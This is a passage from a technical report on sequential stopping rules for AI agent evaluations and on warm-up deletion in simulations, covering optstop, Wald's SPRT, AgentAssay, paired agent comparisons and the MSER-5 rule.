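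If the interval narrows too slowly, a fallback can end the group anyway. The package fits a straight line to the most recent interval widths and stops when the line is almost flat. The final interval may then be much wider than the target, so a reader needs to know which rule ended the evaluation. None of the main validation experiments would have triggered the fallback at its default settings.

The package also has a safeguard against stopping too early when success is very rare. If the estimated score is below 1 percent, it multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with the threshold. In a test on simulated data with a success rate of 0.65 percent, optstop without the safeguard stopped after 120 trials and estimated 2.7 percent. With the safeguard, it stopped after 910 trials and estimated 0.8 percent.

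But that test activated the safeguard for any estimate below 10 percent. An estimate of 2.7 percent is above the default limit of 1 percent, so the default settings might have allowed the same early stop. The safeguard also does not activate for scores close to 100 percent. An evaluator looking for rare harm, such as deleted files, should score harm as 1 and no harm as 0, and probably raise the limit too.

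### Nine experiments and a coverage problem

*Knowing When to Stop* tested the package in nine experiments, none of which involved an agent. Each had about 200 questions and ten trials per question. Three used pass/fail questions in mathematics, science and general knowledge, with GPT-3.5 Turbo or GPT-4o. The other six used WritingBench, a benchmark of writing tasks, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 limited to 50, 500 or 5,000 tokens. Three of these treated the scores as ordered categories and three as continuous numbers.

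Every experiment ran to the end while optstop recorded where it would have stopped. Stopping there would have cut 57 to 97 percent of the trials, and 59 to 84 percent for the pass/fail questions. On a scale from 0 to 1, scores from the shortened and full experiments differed by 0.006 on average and by 0.022 at most.

This comparison shows that the later trials barely changed the score. Both scores come from the same data, though, so they could agree closely and still both be wrong. Ten trials per question is also a generous baseline. When questions differ a lot in difficulty, repeating them adds little information about the average, so a rule can remove most of the repeats without changing the score much.

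The package's own simulation is a better test of coverage, because the true score was known. It used 20, 50 or 100 tasks with ten runs each and no early stopping. Nominal 94 percent intervals contained the true score only about 80 percent of the time. *Knowing When to Stop* attributes the gap to limited data and the indirect way the model estimates the average.

A simpler explanation is that optstop's interval leaves out the variance between tasks, σ_B². The interval is for the average over the tasks in the sample, but the true score in the simulation was the average over all tasks of that kind. In this simulation, σ_B² equals σ_W²/10, so leaving it out makes the interval too narrow by a factor of √2. A 94 percent interval that is too narrow by this factor covers the true score 82 percent of the time, which is close to the simulated coverage.

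If this explanation is right, optstop's intervals may be reasonable for the tasks in a benchmark but too narrow for tasks in general. More runs of the same tasks would lower coverage for tasks in general, because the intervals would keep shrinking while the variance between tasks stayed the same. Early stopping could lower it further, as it does for ordinary intervals.

The order of the tasks also matters, because if the easy ones come first, the group may end before the agent reaches the hard ones. In three of the WritingBench experiments, optstop would have stopped after only 54, 100 and 142 of the 200 questions. Optstop therefore requires a random order, but Inspect, the AISI evaluation software it works with, doesn't shuffle tasks by default.

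### Whether the reason for stopping matters

Suppose two evaluators each see eight passes and two fails, with the second fail on the tenth run. One had planned to do ten runs, and the other had planned to stop at the second fail. If the success rate is p, the probability of eight passes and two fails under the first plan is 45p⁸(1 − p)², because there are 45 ways to arrange two fails among ten runs. Under the second plan it is 9p⁸(1 − p)², because the last run must be a fail and the other fail can be on any of the first nine runs.

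The 45 and the 9 don't depend on p, so they cancel when the evaluators calculate the posterior. With the same prior, both get the same credible interval. This is the stopping rule principle: the posterior depends on the data and the prior, not on the reason for stopping. *Knowing When to Stop* uses this principle to justify checking the interval repeatedly.

Frequentists judge a procedure by how often it would be wrong if repeated, so the plan matters to them. If the true success rate were 0.5, the first evaluator would see at least eight passes 5.5 percent of the time, and the second would reach the tenth run 2.0 percent of the time. The same ten results are therefore significant at the 5 percent level under the second plan but not the first, a difference many Bayesians find absurd.

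Frequentists object that an evaluator who wants to show that an agent's success rate isn't 0.5 could keep adding runs until the 95 percent credible interval excludes 0.5. With no limit on the number of runs, this would eventually work even if the rate were exactly 0.5. Bayesians reply that the 95 percent is an average over the prior. If agents' true success rates followed the prior, a rate of exactly 0.5 would almost never occur, and 95 percent of the credible intervals would contain the true rate under any stopping rule.

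So the dispute is largely about whether to trust the prior. De Heide and Grünwald (2017), in *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians*, showed that the protection against optional stopping can fail when researchers use default priors, chosen for convenience, as they do in most practical applications. The problems ranged from none to severe, depending on the type of prior. Their examples are tests that compare hypotheses, and a rule based on interval width may behave differently. But optstop's default prior is also chosen for convenience, and an agent's success rate below 1 percent is far from the prior's expected value.

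The principle doesn't fully cover optstop's rule for single tasks either, because the prior for each task depends on that task's results. *Knowing When to Stop* acknowledges this and argues that the prior has almost no influence once a task's interval is narrow. Optstop uses a fixed prior when deciding whether to end a group.

Confidence sequences can use a prior too. The simple betting strategy described earlier is equivalent to a prior that treats every success rate as equally plausible. The wealth against a candidate equals its prior density divided by its posterior density, so the evaluator excludes a candidate once its posterior density falls to a twentieth of its prior density. After 246 runs with 80 percent passes, the credible interval from this prior is about 0.75 to 0.85, and the confidence sequence gives 0.71 to 0.88. The wider interval keeps its coverage for every true success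 rate, even if the prior was a bad guess.

### Choosing a guarantee

For the 0.80 agent and a half-width of 0.05, the options compare as follows:

| Method | Approximate runs | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary interval, checked after every run | 246 | Approaches 95% as δ shrinks |
| Credible interval, all rates equally plausible | 245 | 95% on average over the prior |
| Exact pass/fail rules | 274 to 277 | At least 95% if the evaluator follows the rule |
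| Confidence sequence | 810 to 922 | At least 95% under any stopping rule |

An evaluator who has pass/fail results and can commit to one precision target should use an exact rule, since it requires few extra runs. A confidence sequence is more useful when the evaluator can't commit to a rule, or when readers can't check that the rule was followed, as when a developer tests its own agent and decides when to publish.

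A Bayesian width rule suits internal evaluations with many tasks, where the aim is to move runs from tasks with clear results to tasks that need more. A wrong interval does limited harm there, and past evaluations may supply a realistic prior. If a published score is meant to apply beyond the tasks tested, the evaluator should still calculate an interval that includes the variance between tasks.

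With very few runs, a confidence sequence is not much wider than an interval for a fixed number of runs. For the three successes in ten attempts that AISI reported for Claude Mythos Preview, the exact fixed-number interval is 7 to 65 percent. The simple betting strategy gives 4 to 73 percent, and its guarantee would still hold if AISI added attempts one at a time.

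## Stopping when a decision is reached

A company may only need to know whether an agent's success rate is at least 0.90, or whether a new version is better than the old one. Stopping at a fixed half-width can waste runs on such questions. If an agent's true success rate is 0.50, estimating it to within 0.05 takes 385 runs, but about a dozen would usually show that it falls far short of 0.90.

*Knowing When to Stop* distinguishes rules that stop once an estimate is precise enough from rules that stop once the evidence favours one hypothesis. Its package uses the first kind because many language model evaluations are meant to describe performance, not to test a hypothesis. When the result decides whether an agent is deployed, the second kind usually needs fewer runs.

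### Wald's sequential probability ratio test

Wald (1945) introduced the standard rule in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*. The evaluator first chooses a success rate that is good enough (p₀) and one that is unacceptable (p₁). These need a gap between them, because no practical number of runs could separate 0.900 from 0.899. The evaluator also chooses the error rates α, the chance of rejecting an agent whose true rate is p₀, and β, the chance of accepting one whose true rate is p₁.

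After each run, the evaluator calculates how much more probable the results so far would be under p₁ than under p₀. With s successes and f failures, the logarithm of this likelihood ratio is

Λ = s · ln(p₁/p₀) + f · ln((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀))

When the test compares success rates of 0.90 and 0.80, each success lowers Λ by 0.118 and each failure raises it by 0.693, so about six successes offset one failure. The evaluator accepts the agent when Λ falls to a lower boundary, rejects it when Λ rises to an upper boundary, and otherwise runs it again.

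Coad (2020), in *Topics in the Design of Experiments*, derives the boundaries from the error rates. Suppose the evaluator rejects when the likelihood ratio reaches B. Every sequence of results that ends in rejection is then at least B times as probable under p₁ as under p₀. Adding up all these sequences shows that the total chance of rejection is also at least B times as high under p₁, so 1 − β ≥ Bα. The same argument for a lower boundary A gives β ≤ A(1 − α). Treating both as equalities gives

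B = (1 − β)/α and A = β/(1 − α)

With α = 0.05 and β = 0.10, B is 18 and A is 0.105. Their logarithms are 2.890 and −2.251, the same boundaries Maghsoodloo uses for these error rates in *Binomial and Sequential Testing*. The likelihood ratio usually ends slightly past a boundary, so the real error rates differ slightly from the chosen ones, but the inequalities limit them to at most 5.6 and 10.5 percent.

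In practice, the evaluator can work out a table beforehand and just count failures:

| Failures so far | Accept the agent at run | Reject the agent if the latest failure came by run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | – |
| 1 | 26 | – |
| 2 | 33 | – |
| 3 | 40 | – |
| 4 | 47 | – |
| 5 | 54 | 9 |
| 6 | 61 | 16 |
| 7 | 68 | 23 |
| 8 | 75 | 30 |

### The expected number of runs

By Wald's equation, the average final value of Λ equals the average change per run times the average number of runs in the test. If the true rate is 0.90, the average change is 0.9 × (−0.1178) + 0.1 × 0.6931, or −0.0367. Λ ends near −2.251 with probability 0.95 and near 2.890 with probability 0.05, so its average final value is −1.994 and the test takes 54.4 runs on average. If the true rate is 0.80, the average change is 0.0444 and the average final value is 2.376, which gives 53.5 runs. The real averages are somewhat higher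 because Λ jumps past the boundaries.

*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) reports 52 and 34 runs for the same case, but its formulas, which are the ones above, give 54.4 and 53.5, so the correct figure is about 54 for both rates. The paper also compares the test with a fixed sample of 109 runs, although its own formula gives 190. That formula includes a factor of two that is right for comparing two agents. For one agent against a fixed standard, a power calculation gives about 102 runs, so the sequential test saves a little under half, not the 52 and 69 percent that the paper states.

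Wald and Wolfowitz proved that no other test with error rates at least as low needs fewer runs on average at either of the two named rates. The number of runs depends heavily on which rates are named. For Maghsoodloo's example of 0.90 against 0.85, the same formulas give 183 and 194 runs.

Evaluators who run agents in parallel can check the stopping rule after each batch. The argument for the error limits also applies to batches, so the only drawback is some extra runs.

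A plan with few runs can look efficient when it controls only one of the two errors. In *Understanding Binomial Sequential Testing* (2005), the US Department of Defense's Reliability Analysis Center (RAC) gives a two-batch plan for distinguishing a reliability of 0.90 from one of 0.80. The plan tests 20 devices, accepts if at least 16 work and rejects if 13 or fewer do. If 14 or 15 work, it tests 20 more and accepts if at least 33 of the 40 work. It takes 21 to 26 tests on average and wrongly rejects a 0.90 device less than 2 percent of the time, but it accepts a 0.80 device about two times in three. RAC offers the plan as an illustration and doesn't claim it is optimal.

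### When the true rate lies between the two

The agent's true rate will rarely equal either of the named rates. Wald's approximations also cover other values:

| True success rate | Chance of rejection | Average number of runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0% | 20 |
| 0.95 | under 0.1% | 29 |
| 0.90 | 5% | 54 |
| 0.85 | 50% | 79 |
| 0.80 | 90% | 54 |
| 0.70 | 99.7% | 23 |

The test is slowest for an agent whose true rate is near the middle of the range between the two limits, where Λ has almost no tendency to move either way. The average number of runs peaks at about 80, near a true rate of 0.855. A single evaluation can take any number of runs, and at that rate more than one in twenty would still be undecided after 200. Most of these runs are of little use, since an evaluator who chose 0.80 and 0.90 as the limits presumably doesn't mind much which verdict a 0.855 agent gets.

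In this example, even the peak average is below the 102 runs of the fixed test. But with stricter error rates of 0.001 each, the average peaks at about 580 runs, while a fixed test needs about 470. *The Nonparametric Kiefer-Weiss Problem* (2026) warns more generally that the sequential test can need far more observations than a fixed one when the truth matches neither hypothesis.

Kiefer and Weiss asked in 1957 which test has the smallest worst-case average number of observations. Gary Lorden's answer, the 2-SPRT, is close to the best possible, and *Beyond boundaries* (2024) reviews the work that followed from it. To decide between rates of 0.80 and 0.90, the evaluator picks a value between them, such as 0.855, and runs two tests at once. One collects evidence for 0.855 against 0.90, and the other for 0.855 against 0.80. As soon as either 0.90 or 0.80 becomes implausible, the evaluator stops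 and chooses the other. In an example from *Separating Statistical Inference from Experimental Runtime* (2026), with rates of 0.3 and 0.5 and both errors at 5 percent, a test designed for the worst case had a worst-case average of 45.2 observations, compared with 50.8 for Wald's test adjusted to the same error rates.

That is a modest gain, and many evaluators will prefer to cap the number of runs in Wald's test and report "undecided" if they reach the cap. The cap shouldn't be too low. Bhardwaj recommends 30 runs for detecting drops of 15 points or more in routine software releases. With the 10-point gap used here, a cap of 30 would leave about 72 percent of evaluations of a 0.90 agent undecided.

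### AgentAssay

AgentAssay is a framework for testing whether an agent has got worse after a developer changes its prompt, tools or model. Its verdict is pass, fail or inconclusive. It can reach a verdict by comparing a Wilson interval for the success rate with a required rate. With 45 successes in 50 runs, the interval is about 0.79 to 0.96. This contains a required rate of 0.85, so the verdict is inconclusive. At the same observed rate, 200 runs would be enough for a pass. The framework can also use Wald's test. It sends inconclusive cases to a person instead of blocking the release.

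Bhardwaj tested it with five models on shopping, customer support and programming scenarios, using 7,605 runs that cost $227. The average number of tokens per run ranged from 106 to 561 across the models, so the runs were closer to single replies than to the long tasks that make agent evaluation expensive.

One experiment compared Wald's test with a fixed 100 runs, repeating each setup 25 times. Wald's test stopped after 22 runs every time, 78 percent fewer. But the agents succeeded in every run, so Λ fell by the same amount each time and the stopping point was predictable. No agent's success rate had dropped, so the experiment couldn't measure how often the test would detect a drop, and Bhardwaj reports its detection rate as zero. Experiments with deliberately damaged agents were still in preparation.

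The framework also reduces each run to a "fingerprint" of 14 numbers, such as how often the agent used each tool, how many steps it took and what it cost. A statistical test on these fingerprints flagged changes in behaviour 86 percent of the time. Fingerprints can show changes that don't affect the success rate, such as an agent taking twice as many steps to reach the same answer. But the experiment had no known regression to find, and the results don't include a false alarm rate, so the 86 percent is hard to interpret.

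The headline saving of 100 percent comes from analysing recorded runs instead of making new ones. This works for checking whether past runs broke a rule but, as Bhardwaj acknowledges, it can't show whether a new version is worse, because that version has no recorded runs yet.

### Why the success rate at the stop is biased

An evaluator who accepts an agent will probably also want to report its success rate, but the rate observed at the stop tends to be too high because a lucky series of successes can end the test. An agent with a true rate of 0.90 has a 12 percent chance of succeeding in all of its first 20 runs, and the evaluator would then stop with an estimate of 1.00. Every acceptance in the first 61 runs gives an estimate above 0.90. An agent with a true rate of 0.85 might pass at run 33 with 31 successes, which gives an estimate of 0.94.

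Rejected agents have the opposite problem. In this test, the observed rate is always above 0.855 for accepted agents and below 0.855 for rejected ones, whatever their true rates.

Cox described this bias in 1952, according to *Point estimation for adaptive trial designs I* (2021). *Point estimation for adaptive trial designs II* (2022) shows that medical trials that stop early because a treatment looks effective also overestimate its effect, while those that continue to the end underestimate it. The overestimate grows as the sample gets smaller, which is a drawback for a test whose main advantage is that it can stop after 20 runs.

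Over many such evaluations, the total number of successes divided by the total number of runs would still approach the true rate, by Wald's equation. The average of the separate estimates would be biased, because a lucky evaluation of 20 runs counts as much as an evaluation of 100.

Whitehead derived a correction for Wald's test, but the usual confidence interval also needs replacing. Coad warns that this interval is a very poor approximation unless the boundaries are far apart. The simplest honest report gives the verdict and its two error rates. If readers also need a success rate, the evaluator can estimate it from a fresh set of runs or calculate a confidence sequence from the existing ones.

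### Comparing two agents on the same tasks

Wald's test treats the required rate as known. If 0.90 is only the old version's score from 50 runs, that version's true rate could be from about 0.79 to 0.96, so a new version could fail the test without being worse than the old one. To find out which version is better, the evaluator has to treat both rates as uncertain.

Sequential testing began with a comparison of two shell designs. During the Second World War, the US Navy fired them in pairs and recorded which did better each time. An officer objected that an experienced observer could often tell which design was better long before the planned number of firings was complete. Two statisticians passed the problem on to Wald.

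For agents, the natural pair is one run of each version on the same task. If A and B are the results, scored 1 or 0, the variance of their difference is

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

The covariance is positive when both versions tend to succeed on the same tasks. If the old version succeeds on 80 percent of tasks and the new one on 90 percent, the variance of the difference on separate sets of tasks is 0.16 + 0.09, or 0.25. If they share tasks, and the new version alone succeeds on 14 percent of them and the old version alone on 4 percent, the variance is 0.14 + 0.04 − 0.10², or 0.17. For 80 percent power, a fixed test needs about 133 shared tasks, compared with 196 tasks for each version on separate sets.

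The evaluator can also compare the versions sequentially, using only the tasks where their results differ. If the versions are equally good, each should win half of these tasks. Wald's test of a 50 percent win share against a 75 percent win share, with the same error rates as before, takes about 14 to 18 such tasks on average. If the versions differ on 18 percent of tasks, the evaluator would run about 77 to 101 tasks in all. As with optstop, the tasks must come in random order.

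### Common random numbers

Simulation analysts can make their pairs much more alike by using common random numbers. To compare a bank with five tellers to one with six, they simulate both with the same customers, who arrive at the same times and need the same service. A busy day is then busy for both banks, so the difference in waiting times reflects the extra teller more than how busy the day was. The technique works by increasing the covariance between the paired results.

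Common random numbers must be synchronised, meaning that each number must serve the same purpose in both simulations. If the number that sets the seventeenth customer's service time in one simulated bank sets the eighteenth customer's arrival in the other, much of the benefit can disappear. Analysts usually prevent this by giving arrivals and service times separate streams of random numbers.

An evaluator can do part of this with agents by giving both versions the same files, the same simulated customer with the same complaint, and the same tool failures at the same points. In a simulated business, both versions can face the same weather and underlying demand. A customer played by a language model is harder to match, because its replies depend on what the agent has written.

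The model's sampling is the main obstacle, because evaluators often can't control it. Even with identical random draws, two versions will soon choose different tokens because they assign them different probabilities. After that, the same draw might pick a file to open in one run and a word in an explanation in the other.

Pairing by task removes variation in difficulty but leaves most of the randomness within each task. If one version succeeds on a task 80 percent of the time and the other 90 percent, the difference between independent runs has a variance of 0.25. Perfect synchronisation could cut this to 0.09 if the better version succeeded every time the other did. An evaluator who can match only the environment will get an unknown part of that reduction, and should calculate the variance from the observed differences instead of assuming a benefit.

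### How much of a benchmark settles a comparison

In *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?*, Huang (2026) asked how much of a benchmark an evaluator has to run to reach the same verdict on two agents as the full benchmark would give. Huang took published per-task results from SWE-bench, tau-bench (which tests customer service agents) and AppWorld (in which agents write code to operate everyday apps), revealed them in many random orders, and checked what an evaluator would have concluded after every additional 5 percent of the tasks.

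The decision rule used the differences between paired results. It repeatedly resampled the tasks seen so far and gave a verdict only if at least 95 percent of the resamples agreed. It also required enough tasks from each group, such as each software repository in SWE-bench. Otherwise, it left the comparison unresolved.

Huang counted a share of the tasks as sufficient if it met all of these targets:

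- wrong verdicts in at most 5 percent of cases, in either direction
- verdicts without the required mix of tasks in at most 5 percent of cases
- at most 25 percent of comparisons unresolved.

The answer depended on the benchmark and on how large a lead the evaluator required:

| Benchmark | Any lead | Lead above 5 points | Lead above 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| tau-bench | 25% | 30% | 35% |
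| SWE-bench Verified | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| SWE-bench Lite | not even 95% | 55% | 35% |

The high figures come from unresolved comparisons, not wrong verdicts. On SWE-bench Verified, a quarter of the tasks was enough to keep errors within the target, but the rule left 94 percent of comparisons unresolved. On SWE-bench Lite, 27 percent of comparisons were still unresolved after 95 percent of the tasks.

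Some of this reflects the rule more than the benchmark. When Huang required one fewer task from each repository, 75 percent of SWE-bench Lite was enough. The resampling is also probably too cautious near the end. With 15 of 300 tasks left, a lead of ten tasks would rarely disappear, but the result may still be uncertain under resampling, which measures how the lead would vary over new sets of tasks.

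Running the cheapest tasks first was a poor way to save money. On tau-bench, the cheapest quarter of the tasks made up only 11.5 percent of the cost, but it never included the required mix of tasks. When the evaluator had to give a verdict anyway, it wrongly rejected the better agent in four of the five comparisons where that agent led by more than 5 points. These counts are small because the tau-bench data covered only four agents.

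Huang replayed fixed records and did not test online stopping, in which an evaluator makes new runs and decides after each check whether to continue. The percentages therefore do not guarantee an error rate for a live evaluation or for new tasks.

The full benchmark can also pick the wrong agent. In the DeepSWE-preview example, scores had a standard deviation of 1.5 points between passes. If two equally good agents both varied that much, the difference between their scores would have a standard deviation of about 2.1 points, or roughly 11 tasks. If any lead counts as a win, another pass could easily reverse a close result, so a partial run that agrees with the first result may only be matching an outcome that was due to chance.

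## Detecting and deleting the warm-up phase of a simulation

Rules for choosing the number of runs treat each run as a single result. A long-run average, such as the monthly profit of a business that has settled down, is calculated from many observations within a run. Including observations from the warm-up phase, before the business has settled down, can shift the expected value of that average away from the true long-run value. Simulation analysts call this error "initialization bias".

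### A queue that starts empty

McNickle and colleagues calculated this bias for a queue with random arrivals and one server who is busy 90 percent of the time. In units of the average service time, customers wait 9.0 on average in the long run. If the simulation starts with an empty queue, the first customer doesn't wait at all, and the first 726 customers wait 7.81 units on average. Their total wait is about 860 units less than it would be at the long-run average, so the average over a longer run of n customers is too low by about 860/n.

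| Customers in the run | Expected average wait | Bias | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 8.91 | −0.09 | 1.9 |
| 100,000 | 8.99 | −0.009 | 0.6 |
| 1,000,000 | 9.00 | −0.001 | 0.2 |

The standard errors follow from the run lengths McNickle and colleagues calculated for a given precision. They are large because consecutive customers have similar waits. The bias shrinks as 1/n and the standard error only as 1/√n, so in one long run the bias soon becomes unimportant. But splitting the same million customers into 1,000 runs of 1,000 makes the average about 0.86 too low, while the standard error is still around 0.2.

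Deleting the opening observations reduces the bias but leaves less data, which raises the variance. Analysts often judge the trade-off by the mean squared error, which is the squared bias plus the variance. In the run of 10,000 customers, deleting the first 726 removes a squared bias of about 0.007 but raises the variance from about 3.6 to 3.9, so the mean squared error is slightly worse.

The result is very different if the run starts with 113 customers already waiting, as in one of the tests in *MSER-5Y* (Yousefi, 2011). The line takes roughly 1,000 arrivals to clear, and the average wait across 10,000 customers is about 5.7 units too high. The squared bias is about 32, so deleting the warm-up is clearly worthwhile.

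### Welch's plot

Peter Welch's method, from 1983, relies on the analyst's eye:

1. Make several runs of the same length, each from the same starting state.
2. Average the first observation of every run, then the second, and so on.
3. Smooth these averages by replacing each with the mean of itself and its neighbours.
4. Plot the result and delete everything before the point where the curve levels off.

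Averaging across runs makes the warm-up easier to see because it occurs at the same place in every run, while the random variation partly cancels. This may take many runs, though. In the queue above, one customer's wait has a standard deviation of about 10 units in steady state. With ten runs, the averages still have a standard deviation of about 3, enough to hide the final climb from 8 to 9. Smoothing helps less than it would with independent data because neighbouring waits are similar.

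Some analysts plot the cumulative average instead, which gives a smoother curve but keeps rising long after the system has settled, so they tend to delete too much. White and Minnox, whom Yousefi quotes, called Welch's method "an elaborate formalization of visualization". Welch's method is still useful for checking an automatic method, because a plot can reveal a daily cycle or a late jump that a single truncation point would not.

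### Schruben's tests

Lee Schruben's tests, first published in 1982, look for bias by comparing the running total of the output with what it would be if every observation equalled the overall average. Suppose a run produces the series

2, 6, 9, 10, 11, 10, 9, 10, 11, 10

with a mean of 8.8. After two observations the total is 8, but two average observations would make 17.6, so there is a shortfall of 9.6. After five observations the shortfall is 6.0, and after all ten it must be zero. In a series without bias, the shortfall would usually wander to both sides of zero. If the run is long, its scaled path resembles a Brownian bridge, which is Brownian motion that has to end where it began. This gives the probability of a shortfall as large as the one observed.

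One version of the test gives more weight to early shortfalls:

T = √45 · Σ (1 − k/n) · k(Ȳ − Ȳₖ) / (n^1.5 · s)

Ȳ is the overall mean, Ȳₖ is the mean of the first k observations, and the sum runs over every k from 1 to n. For independent data, s is the standard deviation, which the analyst estimates from the later part of the run. The last five observations give s = 0.71, so T = 9.7, far above the 5 percent threshold of about 2.1. Without the first three observations, T is about −0.1, so no sign of bias remains. Real simulation output is rarely independent, so s must usually account for the dependence.

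A test like this shows whether there is bias but not where the warm-up ends. McNickle and colleagues turned it into a deletion method by repeating it:

1. Wait until the output has crossed its running mean 25 times, and treat everything so far as warm-up.
2. Apply Schruben's test to the observations that follow.
3. If the test finds bias, double the length of the warm-up and test again.

For the queue at 90 percent load, this deleted 726 customers on average. Hoad, Robinson and Davies (2010), in *Automating Warm-up Length Estimation*, had less success with repeated testing. They rejected all nine bias tests they considered, and both methods that incorporated them, because the result could switch several times between bias and no bias as the truncation point moved.

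### The marginal standard error rule

The marginal standard error rule, or MSER, needs only one run and no judgement about a plot. White and Minnox introduced it in 1994 under another name. Ideally, an analyst would choose the truncation point with the smallest mean squared error, but that requires knowing the bias. MSER instead chooses the point that would give the narrowest confidence interval if the remaining observations were independent:

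1. For each possible number d of deleted observations, calculate the mean Ȳ of the n − d that remain.
2. Calculate Σ(Yᵢ − Ȳ)²/(n − d)² over the remaining observations.
3. Choose the d that gives the smallest value.

The sum gets smaller when the deleted observations were far from the rest. The denominator also gets smaller with every deletion, which pushes the statistic up. For the series above, the calculation gives:

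| Deleted (d) | Mean of the rest | Sum of squares | Statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.80 | 69.60 | 0.696 |
| 1 | 9.56 | 18.22 | 0.225 |
| 2 | 10.00 | 4.00 | 0.063 |
| 3 | 10.14 | 2.86 | 0.058 |
| 4 | 10.17 | 2.83 | 0.079 |
| 5 | 10.00 | 2.00 | 0.080 |

MSER deletes the first three observations, which raises the estimated mean from 8.8 to 10.1. A much older rule, published by Conway in 1963, deletes the same three. It deletes observations until the first one left is neither the highest nor the lowest of those remaining.

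The table stops at d = 5 because the rule can fail when few observations remain. Deleting nine observations would leave only one, which has no spread, so the statistic would be exactly zero and the rule would select d = 9. In longer series, a few similar values at the end can have the same effect.

*An Evaluation of Contemporary Heuristics for the Startup Problem* (Spratt, 1998) introduced two changes that reduce this problem. The first applies the rule to averages of five consecutive observations, hence the name MSER-5. A run of 1,000 observations becomes 200 averages, and individual extreme values matter less. The second rejects any truncation point in the second half of the run. Such a point may mean that the run was too short for its warm-up, or it may be a chance effect of values at the end of the series. In either case, the analyst should extend the run and apply the rule again.

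The MSER statistic does not account for dependence between observations, so it usually understates the true squared standard error. Analysts therefore need another method to get a valid confidence interval from the remaining data. MSER can still be a sensible guide to how much data to delete. Yousefi reports that Pasupathy and Schmeiser showed the statistic is proportional to the mean squared error in long runs, even for dependent data. White and Robinson argue in *The problem of the initial transient (again), or why MSER works* (2010) that minimising this error is a better aim than finding the most representative starting state.

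### Three thousand artificial data sets

Hoad and colleagues wanted a method that simulation software could apply without expert help. They found 44 methods in the literature and short-listed six based on ease of automation, accuracy, generality and speed. Welch's method failed on ease of automation because someone has to judge when the curve is flat.

The first tests of the shortlisted methods used easy series of 1,000 observations, with a bias large enough to see by eye. In one test, the bias ended abruptly after observation 400. MSER-5 estimated the end at 407 on average, while two other methods estimated it at 17 and 1.5. Another method usually produced no estimate, and the remaining two needed too many runs.

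Hoad and colleagues' main experiment used 2,016 artificial data sets with a known bias lasting for 10 or 40 percent of the series. The bias had seven shapes, including a sudden shift, a straight decline and a rapid exponential decline. They generated each data set 100 times. MSER-5 gave an acceptable truncation point in 92.6 percent of cases. In 64 percent of those it removed at least 95 percent of the bias, and in 77 percent at least 90 percent.

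For each data set, they also averaged the estimates and put a 95 percent interval around that average. The interval contained the true mean for 80.2 percent of data sets after deletion, compared with 7.7 percent without it. An analyst would get different coverage from a single run, because averaging up to 100 estimates makes the interval about a tenth as wide, so even a small remaining bias can make it miss the true mean. The 7.7 percent figure is low partly because they chose severe biases.

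Performance depended heavily on the data:

- MSER-5 removed almost all of the bias when it was a sudden shift, but less when it faded quickly, because the last part of a fading bias is hard to distinguish from random variation.
- Averaging five runs before applying the rule raised the share of cases with at least 95 percent of the bias removed from 52 to 76 percent.
- Strong dependence between observations caused most failures. One of the six dependence patterns accounted for over 88 percent of the rejected truncation points.

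Hoad and colleagues extended the series that MSER-5 had rejected, adding 100 observations at a time. All of them had an acceptable truncation point by the time they had doubled in length.

Another 1,032 data sets had either no bias or a bias that lasted for the whole series. In about 71 percent of the sets with no bias, MSER-5 correctly deleted nothing, and in the rest it usually deleted little. It was less reliable when the bias lasted throughout, rejecting only 61 percent of those series, even excluding constant shifts, which can't be detected from the series alone. When the bias faded exponentially, it accepted nearly 90 percent. An acceptable truncation point is therefore weak evidence that a run has reached steady state.

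### Why MSER-5 did worse on queues

Yousefi tested MSER-5 on five simulated processes with known means, running each 1,000 times. Two were queues at 90 percent load, and a third was a queue at 80 percent load that served the latest arrival first. The fourth was a strongly dependent normal series that started ten standard deviations below its mean, and the fifth was a series with occasional very high values that started far above its mean.

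| Process | True mean | Rejected, 10,000 observations | Average estimate | Rejected, 200,000 observations | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queue, starts empty | 9.00 | 36% | 8.21 | 8% | 8.96 |
| Queue, starts with 113 customers | 9.00 | 41% | 8.03 | 9% | 8.98 |
| Queue, latest arrival served first | 4.00 | 45% | 3.80 | 11% | 3.99 |
| Normal series | 100.00 | 38% | 99.94 | 8% | 100.00 |
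| Lopsided series | 1.91 | 78% | 1.68 | 53% | 1.87 |

Surprisingly, MSER-5 made the bias worse in the first row. Without deletion, the average for 10,000 customers should be about 8.91, a bias of about −0.09, compared with −0.79 with MSER-5. Rejecting runs explains only part of this. Yousefi's version, MSER-5Y, never rejects a run because it considers only truncation points in the first half, and its average was still only 8.36.

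A theorem by Wang and Glynn (2016), in *On the Marginal Standard Error Rule and the Testing of Initial Transient Deletion Methods*, suggests an explanation. They proved that as the run gets longer, the lowest point of a certain random walk determines where MSER cuts. The formula shows roughly how this works. In a long run with mean μ and variance σ², deleting one more observation lowers the statistic only if its squared distance from μ is more than 2σ². So MSER cuts where the running total of

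2σ² − (Yᵢ − μ)²

is lowest. A typical observation adds σ² to the total on average, so the total drifts upwards. Only observations more than about 1.41 standard deviations from the mean pull it down.

In the queue, the mean wait is 9 and the standard deviation is about 10, so even a wait of zero is only 0.9 standard deviations below the mean. In a long run, a wait above about 23 units is long enough for MSER to delete, but no wait is short enough. Averaging in fives barely changes this because consecutive waits are so similar. MSER-5 therefore keeps the quiet opening unless a busy spell follows soon after, in which case it deletes both. Deleting early busy spells makes the remaining average too low, which probably explains much of Yousefi's result. The normal series did not have this problem because its unusually high and low values are equally common.

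Mokashi and colleagues (2010), whose results Yousefi summarises, compared MSER-5 with a more elaborate procedure called N-Skart on the same type of queue. N-Skart divides the output into batches separated by gaps, and adjusts the gaps until the batch averages pass a test for approximate independence. It deletes the first gap as warm-up, because a gap long enough to separate one batch from the next should also be long enough to separate the first batch from the starting state.

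N-Skart performed better than MSER-5, whose estimates were noticeably biased in the shorter runs. With 10,000 customers, MSER-5 also failed in 290 of 1,000 runs. Most such failures may be avoidable. In a similar experiment, failures fell from 360 to 6 when Yousefi searched only the first half of each run and rejected the run only if the best point was exactly at the midpoint. MSER-5Y gave an answer in nearly every run, but its average of 8.36 shows that its estimates were still biased.

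Wang and Glynn also constructed two realistic examples in which at least one version of MSER misjudges the length of the warm-up. They conclude that success depends on which output the analyst measures, and that researchers should test deletion methods on a much wider range of problems.

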